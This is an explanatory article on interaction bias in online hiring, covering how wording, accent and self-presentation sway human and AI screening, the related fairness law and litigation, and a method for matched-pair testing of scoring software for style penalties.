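# Interaction bias in online hiring: how communication style and self-presentation affect who is selected

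## What interaction bias is and where it arises in online hiring

Interaction bias in hiring is unequal evaluation that comes from how a candidate communicates or deals with the hiring process, rather than from the candidate's ability to do the job. For example, two programmers may have done the same share of the same project, but one writes "I led the migration" and the other writes "I helped with the migration". Because of that wording, only the first gets an interview. A plain résumé layout, a regional accent or an email asking how the interview will work could also affect who is selected. Online hiring creates many opportunities for this bias because employers may judge candidates from text and recordings long before speaking with them.

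Communication style is how someone says something, including their wording, dialect, accent, directness, pace and hedging (softening a statement with words like "I think" or "perhaps"). Self-presentation is broader and covers all the choices candidates make about how to show themselves to an employer, including layout, dress, manner and claims about their own ability. *Equitable Evaluation via Elicitation* (Du, Dwork and colleagues, 2026) explains why the difference matters. Software could rewrite everyone's text in one tone, but modest people also leave things out, and rewriting can't restore a skill the candidate never listed. The paper cites LinkedIn's figure that women in the US list 11% fewer skills than men in similar occupations with similar experience. A separate study by Murciano-Goroff, which compared programmers' descriptions of themselves with the code they had written, found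 a gap of about the same size.

A candidate's manner can fairly affect selection when the criterion is job-related, meaning that it measures something the job requires. Clear speech, for example, is part of a call-centre agent's work but has little to do with a warehouse picker's. A seemingly neutral criterion, such as accent, can also be a proxy, meaning that it is correlated with a protected characteristic like race, sex or disability.

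Bias also differs from misjudgement. Lashkari and Cheng (2023), who interviewed ten recruiters and eight job seekers in the tech industry for *Finding the Magic Sauce*, define bias as a leaning that exists before the assessment and favours some people over others. A misjudgement is a wrong conclusion about someone, and it doesn't require comparing them with anyone else. A recruiter who mistakes one nervous candidate for an incompetent one has misjudged, while a recruiter or scoring program that routinely marks down hesitant speakers is biased.

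### From the advert to the decision

The survey *Fairness and Bias in Algorithmic Hiring* (Fabris, Baranowska et al., 2025) divides hiring into four stages. Employers gather candidates in sourcing, narrow the pool in screening, and interview candidates and make offers in selection. The fourth stage, evaluation, comes after hiring but affects later hiring, because ratings of current staff become data for the tools that screen the next applicants.

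Selection begins with the job advert, before candidates write anything. Fabris and colleagues report that stereotypically male wording, such as "leadership" or "delivery", can make a job less attractive to women. *Modeling Fairness in Recruitment AI via Information Flow* (2025), a study of an AI matching tool and the recruiters who use it, warns that how a candidate arrives may matter too, because recruiters might give different weight to people who come through the tool, a database search, LinkedIn or a personal contact.

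The next stage is the application, which may be a résumé, a form, or a profile on a job platform. Self-presentation can affect selection most at this stage, and so can how diligently people use the software. Platforms hold detailed profiles of frequent users and sparse profiles of everyone else, and Fabris and colleagues note that ranking systems penalise people for the missing data.

Screening covers the early stages of hiring, when a system or recruiter decides which candidates go forward. The hiring-software company Greenhouse found that 97% of applications never reach a conversation, according to Human Resources Director's *Employers turn to AI interviews as AI-driven applications surge* (2026). Communication style cannot affect some of this filtering. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data-protection regulator, took evidence from more than 30 employers for *Recruitment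 rewired* (2026), which describes yes/no "kill questions" at the start of the process, such as whether the applicant has the right to work in the UK.

How candidates express themselves can affect selection when software, or a hurried person, reads free text. Increasingly that software is a large language model (LLM), an AI system trained on large amounts of text that can write, summarise and score text, and in some versions audio and video. LLMs also tend to rate text they wrote above equivalent text by a person or another model, a problem called self-preference. People, by contrast, may distrust text that seems machine-written. In a Greenhouse poll of 1,347 recruiters and hiring managers in five countries, also reported by Human Resources Director, 34% said they often reject genuine applicants whose applications strike them as fake or machine-written. Greenhouse sells a remedy, so its figures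 deserve some caution, but these respondents were admitting that they themselves reject real candidates because of how their text looks.

It is hard to tell how much of this work software does at a typical employer. SHRM (2026), the professional association for human resources, puts AI adoption in recruiting at 27%. The résumé company Resume Genius found 79% in a poll of 1,000 US hiring managers, according to CPA Practice Advisor's *8 in 10 Hiring Managers Say They Use AI*. Part of the gap arises because the 79% includes companies that use AI only to write adverts or schedule interviews. In the same poll, the figure for screening or ranking applications was 35%.

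Candidates who get through exchange messages, often with a chatbot that asks basic screening questions and books the interview. In a structured interview, the employer asks every candidate the same questions and scores them on the same written scale, but interviewers can still hear a candidate's accent. In an asynchronous video interview, the candidate records answers to set questions with no interviewer present. Models that score these recordings can use facial expression, sentence length and tone of voice to infer personality and "hireability". Fabris and colleagues point out that this may disadvantage disabled candidates, since someone with a speech impairment may give short answers, and software may misread the eye contact of someone with a sight impairment. The ICO saw no employer using emotion detection in video interviews, but it spoke only to volunteers, so employers with something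 to hide were probably less likely to take part.

Finally, a recruiter decides, usually from a ranked list. The matching tool in *Modeling Fairness in Recruitment AI via Information Flow* showed recruiters the order of candidates without their scores, so a tiny gap between two people could look like a real difference. A small deduction for awkward phrasing at the application stage can move a candidate down several places on that list.

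Fabris and colleagues follow an invented job seeker through the stages of hiring. JS, a mother with a migration background, wants hospitality work. Her hastily completed profile and the date of her last login push her down the rankings. Video-interview software that does not recognise her accent screens her out of some openings. Of the few businesses that interview her, most find her a poor "cultural fit". A bad commute, a missing degree and employers' fear that she will take parental leave also hurt her chances, but these have nothing to do with how she communicates or presents herself. Interaction bias seldom occurs alone, which is one reason it is difficult to spot from outside.

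### What job seekers complain about

The category comes from job seekers' complaints. Researchers in human–computer interaction and AI collected 216,441 posts, written between 2019 and 2023, from r/jobs, a large Reddit forum about finding and leaving work. Two of them labelled 1,000 posts by hand according to whether each was about fairness in hiring, and they agreed almost perfectly on the first 100. A text classifier trained on those labels then marked 28,567 posts, or 13.2% of the total, as being about fairness in hiring.

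The researchers then manually coded 870 posts, tagging each with the concern it expressed and grouping the tags into themes. They stopped when new posts produced no new tags, and a further 100 posts added nothing. The four themes were discrimination over personal attributes, improper interpretations of qualifications, the imbalance of power between job seekers and everyone else, and interaction bias, which has seven kinds.

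| Kind of concern | What it covers | A job seeker's example, reworded |
|---|---|---|
| Communication method | The channel: post or email, company website or recruitment tool | Paper applications had led to jobs; online ones went nowhere |
| Self-presentation approach | Structure and font of a résumé, design of a personal website | After rejections everywhere, the poster wondered if the résumé's design had made things worse |
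| Interview process | Time, order and availability of interviews, time differences | Managers pay more attention early on, so the first candidate sticks in the memory |
| Evaluation method | Unsuitable assessments, unreasonable questions | A pre-employment test asked questions with a classist tone |
| Technical issue | Limits of the software, such as a university missing from its database | A strong phone interviewee kept losing chances to a flawed system |
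| Opt-out decision | Refusing AI evaluation or declining to disclose sensitive facts | Could skipping the "voluntary" questions hurt the application? |
| Questions and feedback | Whether and how a candidate asks questions | Having asked about the format of a technical interview, the poster feared it looked like seeking an unfair edge |

This covers more than communication style. For example, candidates do not choose to go first on a Monday morning, and a classist test question reaches everyone who takes the test. In all seven cases, the worry is that something about the encounter that is irrelevant to the work determined the outcome.

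The researchers acknowledge that job seekers' posts typically did not, and could not, give direct evidence of interaction bias. Some job seekers assumed in advance that employers would penalise a certain manner, and others had been rejected and were looking for a reason. In the case of the poster who trusted paper applications, the online system may have been at fault, or the employers who accept paper may be small and local and have fewer applicants. A rejected applicant cannot tell which explanation is right. Rejection may also affect how applicants remember their interviews. Lashkari and Cheng cite a survey by Rozario and colleagues in which unsuccessful applicants were more likely than successful ones to see bias in their interviews.

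The forum has its own slant. Nearly half of Reddit's users are in the US, and the researchers expect low-income, blue-collar and older job seekers to be underrepresented. Nor does the 13.2% measure how common interaction bias is, because it spans all four themes and counts posts, not hiring decisions. The study is best used as a list of suspects. (Its authors also use it to propose design changes, such as prompts that make recruiters reflect on their reasons.)

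A matched-pair test checks a suspected source of interaction bias by having an evaluator judge two versions of the same content that differ in one feature, such as accent or hedging. When the versions differ only in style, the difference in score or pass rate is the style penalty.

### A second meaning of the term

Fabris and colleagues use "interaction biases" in a different sense, even though their survey and the r/jobs study share authors. They mean biases in how employers interact with hiring tools. Recruiters look mostly at the top of a ranking, so people lower down get little exposure. They also rely too heavily on the software's recommendations, or search for such specific credentials and keywords that they never see an unusual candidate who has the right skills. These habits can amplify tiny differences in a tool's output.

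Both kinds of interaction bias can contribute to a single rejection. If software lowers a candidate's score for hedging, that is interaction bias in the job seekers' sense. If a recruiter then never scrolls down far enough to see that candidate, that is interaction bias in the survey's sense. The two need different checks, because a matched-pair test on the software would detect the lower score but not the recruiter's failure to scroll. Anyone who sees the term in an audit or a vendor's brochure should find out which interaction it refers to.

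### Fairness to individuals and fairness between groups

The r/jobs researchers place interaction bias mainly under individual fairness, the idea that similar candidates should be treated similarly. *Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011) defines this idea mathematically. Each pair of candidates has a distance between them, from 0 (alike for the purposes of the job) to 1 (completely unlike), and each candidate has a probability of passing. Two candidates' probabilities may differ by no more than the distance between them. For example, if the distance is 0.05 and one candidate has a 60% chance, the other must have between a 55% and a 65% chance. If hedging is irrelevant to the job, a hedged and an unhedged version of the same answer are at distance zero, so both must have the same chance of passing, and any penalty for hedging breaks the rule.

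Group fairness instead requires equal outcomes across groups such as men and women. One common measure is the impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group, so 1 means parity. If 100 men and 100 women apply and the employer picks 20 of each, the impact ratio is 1. But if the employer picked the best self-promoters in each group, modest people of both sexes lost out, and the ratio does not reflect this. Binns (2019), in *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness*, notes that group measures can miss unfairness to people whom anti-discrimination law does not define as a group, and this includes modest people.

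Hiring research has mostly focused on group fairness. In their review of fairness measures, Fabris and colleagues found only one article on individual fairness. Du and colleagues' approach falls between the two. They score personality traits from a candidate's text and require errors in the skill estimate to be nearly uncorrelated with those traits, which treats manner much as group fairness treats sex or race.

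Interaction bias mainly affects individuals, but it can also affect groups because their communication styles often differ. A preference for one accent is unfair to individuals who have another, and if the disfavored accent belongs mostly to one ethnic group, the preference will also lower that group's impact ratio.

The two kinds of fairness can also seem to conflict. Binns imagines an employer who adjusts a screening model so that it stops favouring men, after which a rejected man points to women with very similar qualifications who got interviews. Binns argues that such conflicts come from unstated assumptions about the case, not from rival principles. The 11% gap in listed skills fits that argument well. Helping women looks like favouring less qualified candidates if employers go by the profiles, but the profiles understate what the women can do, so much of the conflict goes away when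 employers compare actual skills.

The result then depends on how the distance between two candidates is measured. Dwork and colleagues thought a regulator or a civil rights organisation might supply this measure, and they wanted it to be public and open to debate. They considered obtaining it one of the hardest parts of their scheme. For an employer, it means stating which differences in how people communicate matter for the job.

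## Deciding which parts of communication the job requires

An employer can work out which differences in communication matter by looking at what the job involves. Call centre work requires clear speech, but the job of a software engineer on a team that plans and reviews its work in writing depends little on speech. Giving that engineer a lower interview score because strangers find them hard to follow would be a style penalty.

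An employer therefore can't settle job-relatedness once for the whole company. The name of a score doesn't settle it either, because a score named after a skill the job needs can also measure something else, a problem test designers call contamination. In *It Works Without Words*, for example, researchers argue that language skill contaminates traditional workplace tests of how well people read others' emotions. Someone working in a second language may see that a colleague is resentful but lose marks for not knowing the word "resentful". The researchers therefore built a test that uses no language.

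Factors unrelated to the skill being measured can affect a hiring score at several points. Speech-recognition software may transcribe accented speech incorrectly, and a model then scores the content of the faulty transcript. An interviewer may give a fluent speaker a high mark for "problem solving" because the answer was pleasant to listen to. A model trained on past ratings will reproduce earlier raters' preferences, including any preference for people who talked like them. A useful check on any score is to ask what would raise it other than the skill it is named for.

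### From tasks to criteria

The employer starts by listing when the job requires communication, with whom, through what channel, and what goes wrong if it fails. People who do the job should write this list, because recruiters are more likely to describe a good interviewee.

Each task then needs a minimum level, stated as something a listener or reader can do afterwards. For example, whether a caller wrote down the right reference number is easier to check than whether an agent "communicates clearly". Candidates get no extra credit for polish above the minimum. The employer can test the level on current staff, and if good agents fail, it is too high. The Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which US agencies adopted in 1978, similarly tell employers to set pass marks in line with the normal proficiency of their workforce.

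Next, the employer decides how to observe each task. The closer the exercise is to the work, the less room there is for contamination by skills the job doesn't require. For example, a role-played call shows whether a candidate can calm an angry customer, whereas an interview question shows how well they can talk about doing so.

The last step is to remove "confidence", "polish" and "culture fit" unless a task on the list would fail without them. Sometimes these words stand for a real requirement. If "confidence" turns out to mean that an agent tells callers what will happen next, the employer can score that instead. Under the Uniform Guidelines, an employer could not defend a measure of a trait such as personality or leadership just because the test's content resembled the job. The employer needed other evidence, such as a link between scores and performance.

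For a software engineer and a telephone customer-service agent, the result might look like this:

| Job | Communication task | Minimum level | How the employer observes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software engineer | Explain a design choice to the team in writing | A teammate who reads it can state the choice, the reason and the main drawback | Short written exercise; an engineer checks for those points and ignores grammar that doesn't hide the meaning |
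| Software engineer | Review a colleague's code | The colleague could fix the fault from the comment alone | Comments on a sample file with known faults |
| Software engineer | Ask when a requirement is unclear | Notices the gap and asks before building | Exercise with a deliberate gap; typed and spoken questions count equally |
| Customer-service agent | Give details by phone | Listeners can write down a reference number and two instructions after at most one repeat | Test call over phone audio, with several listeners from different backgrounds |
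| Customer-service agent | Find out what the caller needs | Identifies the problem in a scripted call | Role-play with the same script for every candidate |
| Customer-service agent | Deal with an angry caller | Acknowledges the complaint and states the next step | The same role-play, scored on those two actions |

The engineer's job doesn't require a particular accent, pace, level of eye contact or résumé design. The employer can also ignore whether a candidate says "I led" or "I helped" and ask what they actually did. The agent's dress and facial expression don't matter because the caller never sees them. Accent isn't in the agent's rows either, because the test is whether listeners get the reference number, and a candidate with a strong accent can pass it.

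Hedging is a harder case. An engineer who writes "I think the fault is in the cache" may be reporting the evidence accurately, and marking that down would reward overconfidence. But when company policy guarantees a refund on Friday, an agent who says "I think your refund will come on Friday" leaves the caller unsure and likely to call again. In the table, the employer could fairly score hedging only in the agent's statement of the next step.

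Job titles are too coarse to show which communication tasks a job requires. An agent who works by text chat has written tasks instead of spoken ones. If one engineer in a team of eight will present to clients, the employer should add that task to the requirements for that post only.

### The case for scoring manner, and the case against

In work with customers, manner is part of the service, and employers who ignore it may hire people who do the job badly. Some evidence for this comes from a marketing agency that gave the agents in its outbound call centre Emotify, an emotional-intelligence test sold to employers by Criteria Corp, and compared their scores with their results at work. Criteria Corp's *Call Center Uses Emotional Intelligence to Predict Performance in Reps* reports that higher scorers made more sales and had longer, better conversations. The summary gives no figures and comes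 from the company that sells the test, but the link is plausible. Other employers can check it by tracking how recruits perform once hired, as a field experiment in customer-service hiring has done.

Supporters can also argue that manner, unlike age or sex, is something a candidate can learn to change, and that one who practises for an interview has shown some of the effort the job will need.

Scores for communication style can correlate with class, sex, first language and disability. People whose parents work in offices pick up office manners growing up, while others have to study them. US federal employment law doesn't protect social class as such, so an employer may be able to penalise its markers legally. Women in the US list fewer skills than comparable men, as the LinkedIn figure showed, so scoring profiles on boldness favours men. Few adults completely lose the accent of their first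 language, and coaching can't be relied on to remove a stammer.

Disability groups and civil-rights lawyers have made the same objection to personality tests. In an earlier complaint about the consultancy Aon, the American Civil Liberties Union objected to scoring traits such as positivity and liveliness, which it said were not clearly job-related. The complaint, quoted by Legal Dive, claimed an "inherent overlap" between the traits in Aon's personality test and characteristics close to the diagnostic criteria for autism. It also said that Aon's video-interview tool used AI to pick out remarks that matched those traits, so a candidate could face the same problem in both the test and the interview.

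If a person can learn a phone manner in a week, the employer can teach it in the first week, which is also a reason not to select applicants on it. The Uniform Guidelines advised employers against selecting on skills that people normally learn in a brief orientation, when doing so had an adverse impact.

A communication style can predict good performance without being something the job requires. If some callers buy less from agents whose accents they dislike, sales data will appear to justify an accent penalty. But those sales reflect the callers' prejudice, and US employers can't use customers' prejudice as a defence. An employer has a strong case for counting style if it can name a task that fails without it, but a weak one if it can show only that people with a certain manner do well.

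### Style under US discrimination law

Since the Supreme Court decided *Griggs v. Duke Power* in 1971, US law has covered hiring rules that look neutral but shut out one group more than others, even if the employer didn't intend to discriminate. Lawyers call this disparate impact. The power company required a high-school diploma and passing scores on general tests for jobs that people without them were already doing well. The Court held that a test must "measure the person for the job and not the person in the abstract".

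Under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, as amended in 1991, applicants in such a case must first show that a particular practice, such as a "polish" score, causes a disparity by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. The impact ratio is a common way to express that disparity. The employer must then prove that the practice is job-related for that position and consistent with business necessity. Applicants can still win if they identify an alternative that would serve the employer's needs with less disparity and the employer refuses to adopt it. A task list that the employer wrote before seeing any candidates is useful evidence of business necessity, and a work sample is the kind of alternative that applicants would point to.

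*A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* (Burrows, 2026) gives one test for any screening device: "does it actually measure what the job requires?" Burrows, a former chair of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces these laws, also warns that the Trump administration is attacking disparate-impact protection. An executive order of April 2025 told federal agencies to give disparate-impact cases low priority but left the statute in place, so applicants can still sue.

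The EEOC's 2016 guidance on national-origin discrimination allowed an employer to base a decision on accent only with evidence that the job requires effective spoken English and that the person's accent materially interferes with it. In two appeals-court cases, the outcome depended on the job. Honolulu refused Manuel Fragante a clerk's job in its motor-vehicle licensing office, although he had the top score of 721 people on the written exam. The court sided with the city in 1989 because the clerk had to answer the public's questions at the counter and by phone. In *Carino v. University of Oklahoma* (1984), the court ruled for a dental-laboratory supervisor whose accent had not interfered with his work. This reasoning matches the two-job example. However, Honolulu's interviewers judged Fragante's speech in a short interview, and a call test with several listeners would have produced better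 evidence for either side.

Disability law goes further and may require an employer to change an assessment for one person. Under the Americans with Disabilities Act (ADA), when a disability impairs someone's speaking, sensory or manual skills, the employer must choose and run tests so that the results reflect the skill being tested, not the impairment. This rule doesn't apply to tests meant to measure the impaired skill. An engineer who stammers can therefore ask to explain a design in writing. An employer hiring phone agents may test speech, but may still have to allow extra time or make another adjustment.

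In 2022 the EEOC described video-interview software that judges problem-solving from speech patterns, and said it was unlikely to score someone with a speech impediment fairly. The agency took that guidance off its website in January 2025, but the ADA's rule on tests doesn't depend on it. The ACLU has alleged a similar problem against the software company Intuit and the interview platform HireVue. Law and the Workplace's *Another Legal Challenge to an AI Interviewing Tool* (2025) reports that an applicant with a hearing disability allegedly received AI-generated advice to "practice active listening". HireVue told HR Dive that Intuit hadn't used its AI assessment.

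### Mobley v. Workday

In *Mobley v. Workday*, job seekers are trying to apply these laws to the maker of the screening software. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued in February 2023 after more than 100 rejections from employers that use Workday's recruiting tools. HR Dive reports that many rejections arrived at once or in the middle of the night, so he inferred that no person had made them. *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (BIN 1340 Dayton, 2026) reports that his résumé names Morehouse College, a historically Black college, and that the plaintiffs say this could have indicated his race.

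Judge Rita Lin rejected the claim that Workday meant to discriminate but let the disparate-impact claims go ahead. In 2026 she also held that federal age-discrimination law covers applicants, and Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* records that in July she refused Workday an immediate appeal on that point. On 22 June she allowed claims under California's Fair Employment and Housing Act, even from people who live outside the state, because Workday allegedly designs and runs its tools from California. She dismissed one plaintiff's race claim only because the plaintiff had added it without permission.

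The part of the June ruling most relevant to communication concerns a plaintiff with asthma and a history of cancer. According to Maatman, Brown and Underwood in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*, she alleges that hiring algorithms can treat medical leave, or patterns that fit treatment and recovery, as proxies for illness. Lin let the claim proceed without deciding whether the software did this. Applicants could make a similar argument about short spoken answers or a flat voice.

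The plaintiffs asked the court on 14 September to certify the case as a class action. On 10 November Workday opposed the request and moved to break up the group of more than 15,000 people who have joined the age claim, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027. No court has yet found that the software discriminated.

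Workday argues that employers make the decisions, and that for most of the 15,000 there is no evidence that its AI scored them. It adds that the plaintiffs' own declarations describe the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that had not. But the plaintiffs cite testimony that Workday's system handled more than 356 million applications in 2024 and more than 27 million job offers, or about 13 applications per offer. Most applicants would be rejected or ignored with or without the AI, so these outcomes can't show whether it did harm.

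Comparing pass rates for similar candidates would be more informative, but the plaintiffs can't get Workday's own comparisons. Workday told HR Dive that it rigorously tests its products and that they consider only job qualifications. Maatman, Brown and Underwood report in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing* that on 29 May a magistrate judge ruled that attorney-client privilege protects the bias-testing data. Employers who buy screening software should therefore ask for test results before signing, or run the tests themselves.

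Style can also affect an assessment of "only job qualifications." One of the disputed features, Candidate Skills Match, compares the job posting with a résumé, which is a candidate's own description of their qualifications. Two people with the same experience can word it differently. A matched-pair test could measure how much the wording changes Workday's results.

### The EU's ban on inferring emotions

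The EU has banned one way of judging people's manner, which is using AI to infer their emotions in the workplace or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban, in Article 5 of the AI Act, has applied since 2 February 2025. Under the European Commission's guidelines of February 2025, which don't bind courts, "workplace" includes recruitment, so the ban also protects job candidates. Companies that break it risk fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

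The Commission reads the ban as covering inferences from biometric data, such as a face, a voice or the way someone types. That would include software that scores a candidate's enthusiasm from tone of voice in a recorded interview, but not software that infers enthusiasm from the words in a transcript, although both might penalise the same quiet people. Software may also detect that a candidate is smiling, as long as it doesn't infer an emotion from the smile.

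Software outside the ban on inferring emotions can still count as high-risk. The Act puts AI that filters applications or evaluates candidates in this category, which brings duties on data quality, documentation and human oversight. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment called the Digital Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the new date for recruitment tools as 2 December 2027. The ban still applies in the meantime.

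### The dispute over Emotify

The EU ban probably wouldn't cover Emotify, the test from the call-centre study, because the candidate is the one reading other people's emotions. In the US, though, the test is now part of a dispute over whether jobs require this ability. On 6 October 2026 the ACLU asked California's Civil Rights Department to investigate Criteria. ACLU (2026) argues that Emotify closely resembles the clinical tests for autism and related conditions, and may screen out qualified people who have them. Colin Killick of the Autistic Self Advocacy Network adds that employers routinely reject qualified autistic people over things like eye contact and small talk.

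Criteria Corp's *Emotify Information Brief* (2020) describes three timed games. In Matching Faces, the candidate has three seconds to decide whether a face and a word match, and does this 30 times. In Emotional Ties, the candidate reads 20 situations and predicts the emotions that will follow. In Emotions in Action, the candidate reads 14 short scenarios and picks the best way to manage the feeling involved.

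The ACLU's press release includes no reply from Criteria, but the company had already defended the test in its own documents. Criteria argues that emotional intelligence is an ability, like reasoning, and that research links it to performance in many jobs. Emotify's scores are fairly stable, with a correlation of 0.77 between two sittings about two weeks apart, where 1 would mean identical rankings. They also correlate with scores on established tests of emotional understanding (0.57). This supports the claim that Emotify measures what similar tests measure, but if those tests also measure unrelated skills, Emotify may too. Matching a word to a face in three seconds, for example, requires reading quickly as well as recognizing the expression quickly.

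The evidence that the trait matters at work is thinner. Among 931 people, Emotify scores had a correlation of −0.19 with reporting a lot of conflict at work and −0.12 with finding stressful events hard to get through. Squaring these correlations shows that the scores account for about 4% and 1% of the variation. Criteria's promotional material describes the same results by saying that below-average scorers are "twice as likely" to report such problems, which is much less informative. Both outcomes were self-reported, and nobody measured the people's work.

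A better study, Criteria Corp's *Emotify Helps Companies Hire Well-Rounded Team Players*, compared test scores with managers' ratings of 113 employees in South Africa. Those who scored average or above had a mean performance rating of 5.99, against 4.67 for the rest. The gap is large, but seniority or education might explain some of it, because the employees ranged from semi-skilled staff to top management in several industries. The ratings also covered kindness, composure under pressure and open-mindedness, which managers judge partly by manner. If managers underrate an autistic employee who seems distant, a test that also underrates that employee will look valid. Criteria reports no separate results for autistic people, and the ACLU's press release gives no pass rates for them, so the size of any disparity is unknown.

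Part of the ACLU's complaint would stand even if Criteria proved its case on performance. Under the ADA and California law, an employer may not require a medical examination or ask about disability before making a conditional job offer, though it may ask whether the applicant can do the job. The ACLU says Emotify is such an examination because it is likely to reveal a disability. *Karraker v. Rent-A-Center* (2005) is a precedent of sorts. An appeals court held in that case that an employer's use of the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory was a medical examination, as a federal court in California described it in *Khankin v. CSL Behring LLC* (2025). But psychologists developed that inventory to diagnose mental illness, whereas Criteria built Emotify for hiring. The department would have to decide whether resembling a clinical test is enough to make Emotify a medical examination.

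Jobs differ in whether they need the skills that Emotify tests, and Criteria's own advice on this is hard to defend. Criteria Corp's *Emotify* recommends the test for jobs that require strong interpersonal skills, such as management, sales and customer service. A separate Criteria Corp overview tells employers to use it "for any role". In the task lists above, neither the engineer nor the telephone agent has a task that involves reading a face, although customer service is on both of Criteria's lists. All three games use faces or written text, but a telephone agent has to notice anger in a voice. A role-played call would test that directly.

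## Designing a test that changes only the style

Once an employer has decided what kind of communication a job requires, other differences in style should not affect a candidate's score. Comparing real applicants can't show whether they do, because people who hedge may also differ from other applicants in experience and schooling. A matched-pair test avoids this problem by putting the same answer through the same screening in two styles, such as with and without hedging.

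### Where the method comes from

One source of the method is the matched-guise experiment in linguistics. In a 1960 study, the psychologist Wallace Lambert and colleagues in Montreal recorded bilingual people reading the same passage in French and in English. Students who heard the recordings thought every voice belonged to a different person. English-speaking students rated the English voices higher on traits such as intelligence, and French-speaking students mostly did too. The speakers were the same people, so the students were reacting to the language. The linguist John Baugh later used the idea outside the laboratory, phoning Californian landlords about advertised flats and speaking in three different dialects. In mostly white areas, he got fewer viewings when he used an African American or Mexican American dialect.

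The design also draws on the correspondence study, in which economists send invented applications to real vacancies, vary a detail such as the name, and count the callbacks. The largest in the US is by Patrick Kline and colleagues. According to *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026), Kline's team sent about 83,000 applications to 108 large companies between 2019 and 2021, varying signs of race, sex and age while keeping the résumés equally appealing in other respects. An employer who received the same résumé twice under two names would notice, so economists have to compare averages over thousands of applications that aren't identical.

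A style-only test is much easier to run on software. If a program scores each application separately, the first version doesn't affect the second's score, so the tester can submit both. But the test is less realistic than a correspondence study, which captures everything an employer does, including what the recruiter does after the software has finished.

### Building the pairs

The tester first chooses a style feature that none of the job's listed tasks require, and defines it narrowly enough that two people would agree on whether an answer has it. *I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?* (Kharchenko, Roosta and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of hedged and confident interview answers, defines hedging by four kinds of wording, with examples such as "I believe", "might", "sort of" and "it seems like". If answers rewritten to add hedging also became apologetic, either change could explain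 a lower score.

Past candidates' answers, used with permission, make better pairs than invented ones because they vary in quality. If every answer is excellent, both versions pass every time and the test shows no penalty, even when the software would mark down an average answer for hedging. It also helps to start half the pairs from plain answers and add hedges, and start the other half from hedged answers and remove them. Editing can make text clumsier, and this way the edited version isn't always the hedged one.

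A tester who uses an LLM to rewrite text, as Kharchenko and colleagues did with OpenAI's GPT-4o, has to watch for self-preference. If the LLM wrote only the hedged versions, a scoring model might favour them for that reason, which would hide part of the penalty for hedging. The simplest fix is to have the LLM rewrite both versions.

People who know the job and didn't write the pairs should then check that both versions have the same content. They read the versions side by side and mark any fact, skill or degree of responsibility that appears in only one. The tester repairs or discards any pair with such a difference.

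A few control pairs are worth adding, in which both versions are plain but worded differently ("I fixed the error", "I corrected the error"). If scores differ as much within these pairs as within the hedged pairs, the software is reacting to any change in wording rather than to hedging in particular.

Finally, the tester scores each version several times, in random order and in separate sessions, and compares the results using a pass mark fixed in advance. Repeats are necessary because an LLM can give the same text different scores on different runs. Kharchenko and colleagues ran each condition 20 times for every model.

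### What goes wrong

The most common problem is probably a rewrite that changes the meaning. "I think the main lesson was to test earlier" makes the same point as "The main lesson was to test earlier", because both are opinions. But "I think I fixed the outage" is a weaker claim than "I fixed the outage", and an interviewer would be right to ask a follow-up question. Test designers should therefore add hedges only to opinions and judgements, not to statements about what the candidate did. Length can also distort the results, because hedged answers are longer and some scoring programs may score longer answers higher or lower.

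Voice tests also need voices that sound real. Synthetic speech is cheap and lets the tester use exactly the same words in any accent, but it may lack the pauses, restarts and background noise of a person answering at home, and the accent may be a caricature. Speech-recognition software could transcribe such a voice more accurately than a real speaker's, in which case the test understates the penalty, or less accurately, in which case it overstates it. Recording one actor in two accents, as in Lambert's experiment, keeps the speaker constant, but the actor may sound stilted in one of them. A tester can at least ask listeners who share the accent whether it sounds real, and check some of the results with recordings of several genuine speakers.

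Too few repeats make the results noisy. If an answer passes 70% of the time whichever way it is worded, its two versions, scored once each, will get different results 42% of the time by chance. Scoring each version five times and taking the majority result lowers this to 27%. Repeats can't substitute for testing more answers, because scoring ten answers 20 times each measures only those ten precisely, and they might be unusual.

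The last failure is testing a model alone when the employer uses a product built on it. The product may add a transcription step, the vendor's instructions, a scoring guide and a pass mark, and each can create or remove a style penalty. For example, a deduction of 0.3 points on a five-point scale affects far more candidates if the pass mark is close to where most of them score. The tester should therefore submit the pairs the way a candidate would, and repeat the test when the vendor updates the product.

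### A worked example

Suppose an employer tests its interview-scoring product on 200 answers, each in a plain and a hedged version. It scores every version five times, and a version passes if it passes in at least three of the five. The results are as follows:

| | Hedged version passes | Hedged version fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Plain version passes** | 75 | 45 | 120 |
| **Plain version fails** | 9 | 71 | 80 |
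| **Total** | 84 | 116 | 200 |

The plain versions pass 120 times out of 200, or 60%, and the hedged versions 84 times, or 42%. The style penalty is 18 percentage points. The ratio of the two pass rates is 42/60 = 0.70, so a hedged answer is 70% as likely to pass as a plain one.

To find out whether luck could explain this, the employer can use McNemar's test, which the psychologist Quinn McNemar published in 1947 for paired yes/no results. The 146 pairs in which both versions passed or both failed contain no information about which style does better, so the test ignores them. That leaves 54 pairs. If hedging made no difference, these should split about evenly, with 27 passing only when plain and 27 only when hedged. The actual split is 45 to 9, which is 18 away from the expected number on each side. The statistic squares each gap, divides it by the expected number and adds the two:

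(45 − 27)²/27 + (9 − 27)²/27 = 12 + 12 = 24

The usual shortcut gives the same result, (45 − 9)²/54 = 1,296/54 = 24. If style had no effect, a value above 3.84 would occur one time in 20, and a value of 24 or more about one time in a million. The employer can be confident that the penalty is real, and its 95% confidence interval is about 11 to 25 points.

The pairing makes the test much more sensitive. If the 200 plain and 200 hedged answers had come from 400 different people, with the same pass rates, the equivalent statistic would be about 13. With only 20 pairs in the same proportions, the statistic would be 2.4, and the employer couldn't rule out luck even though the penalty was just as large.

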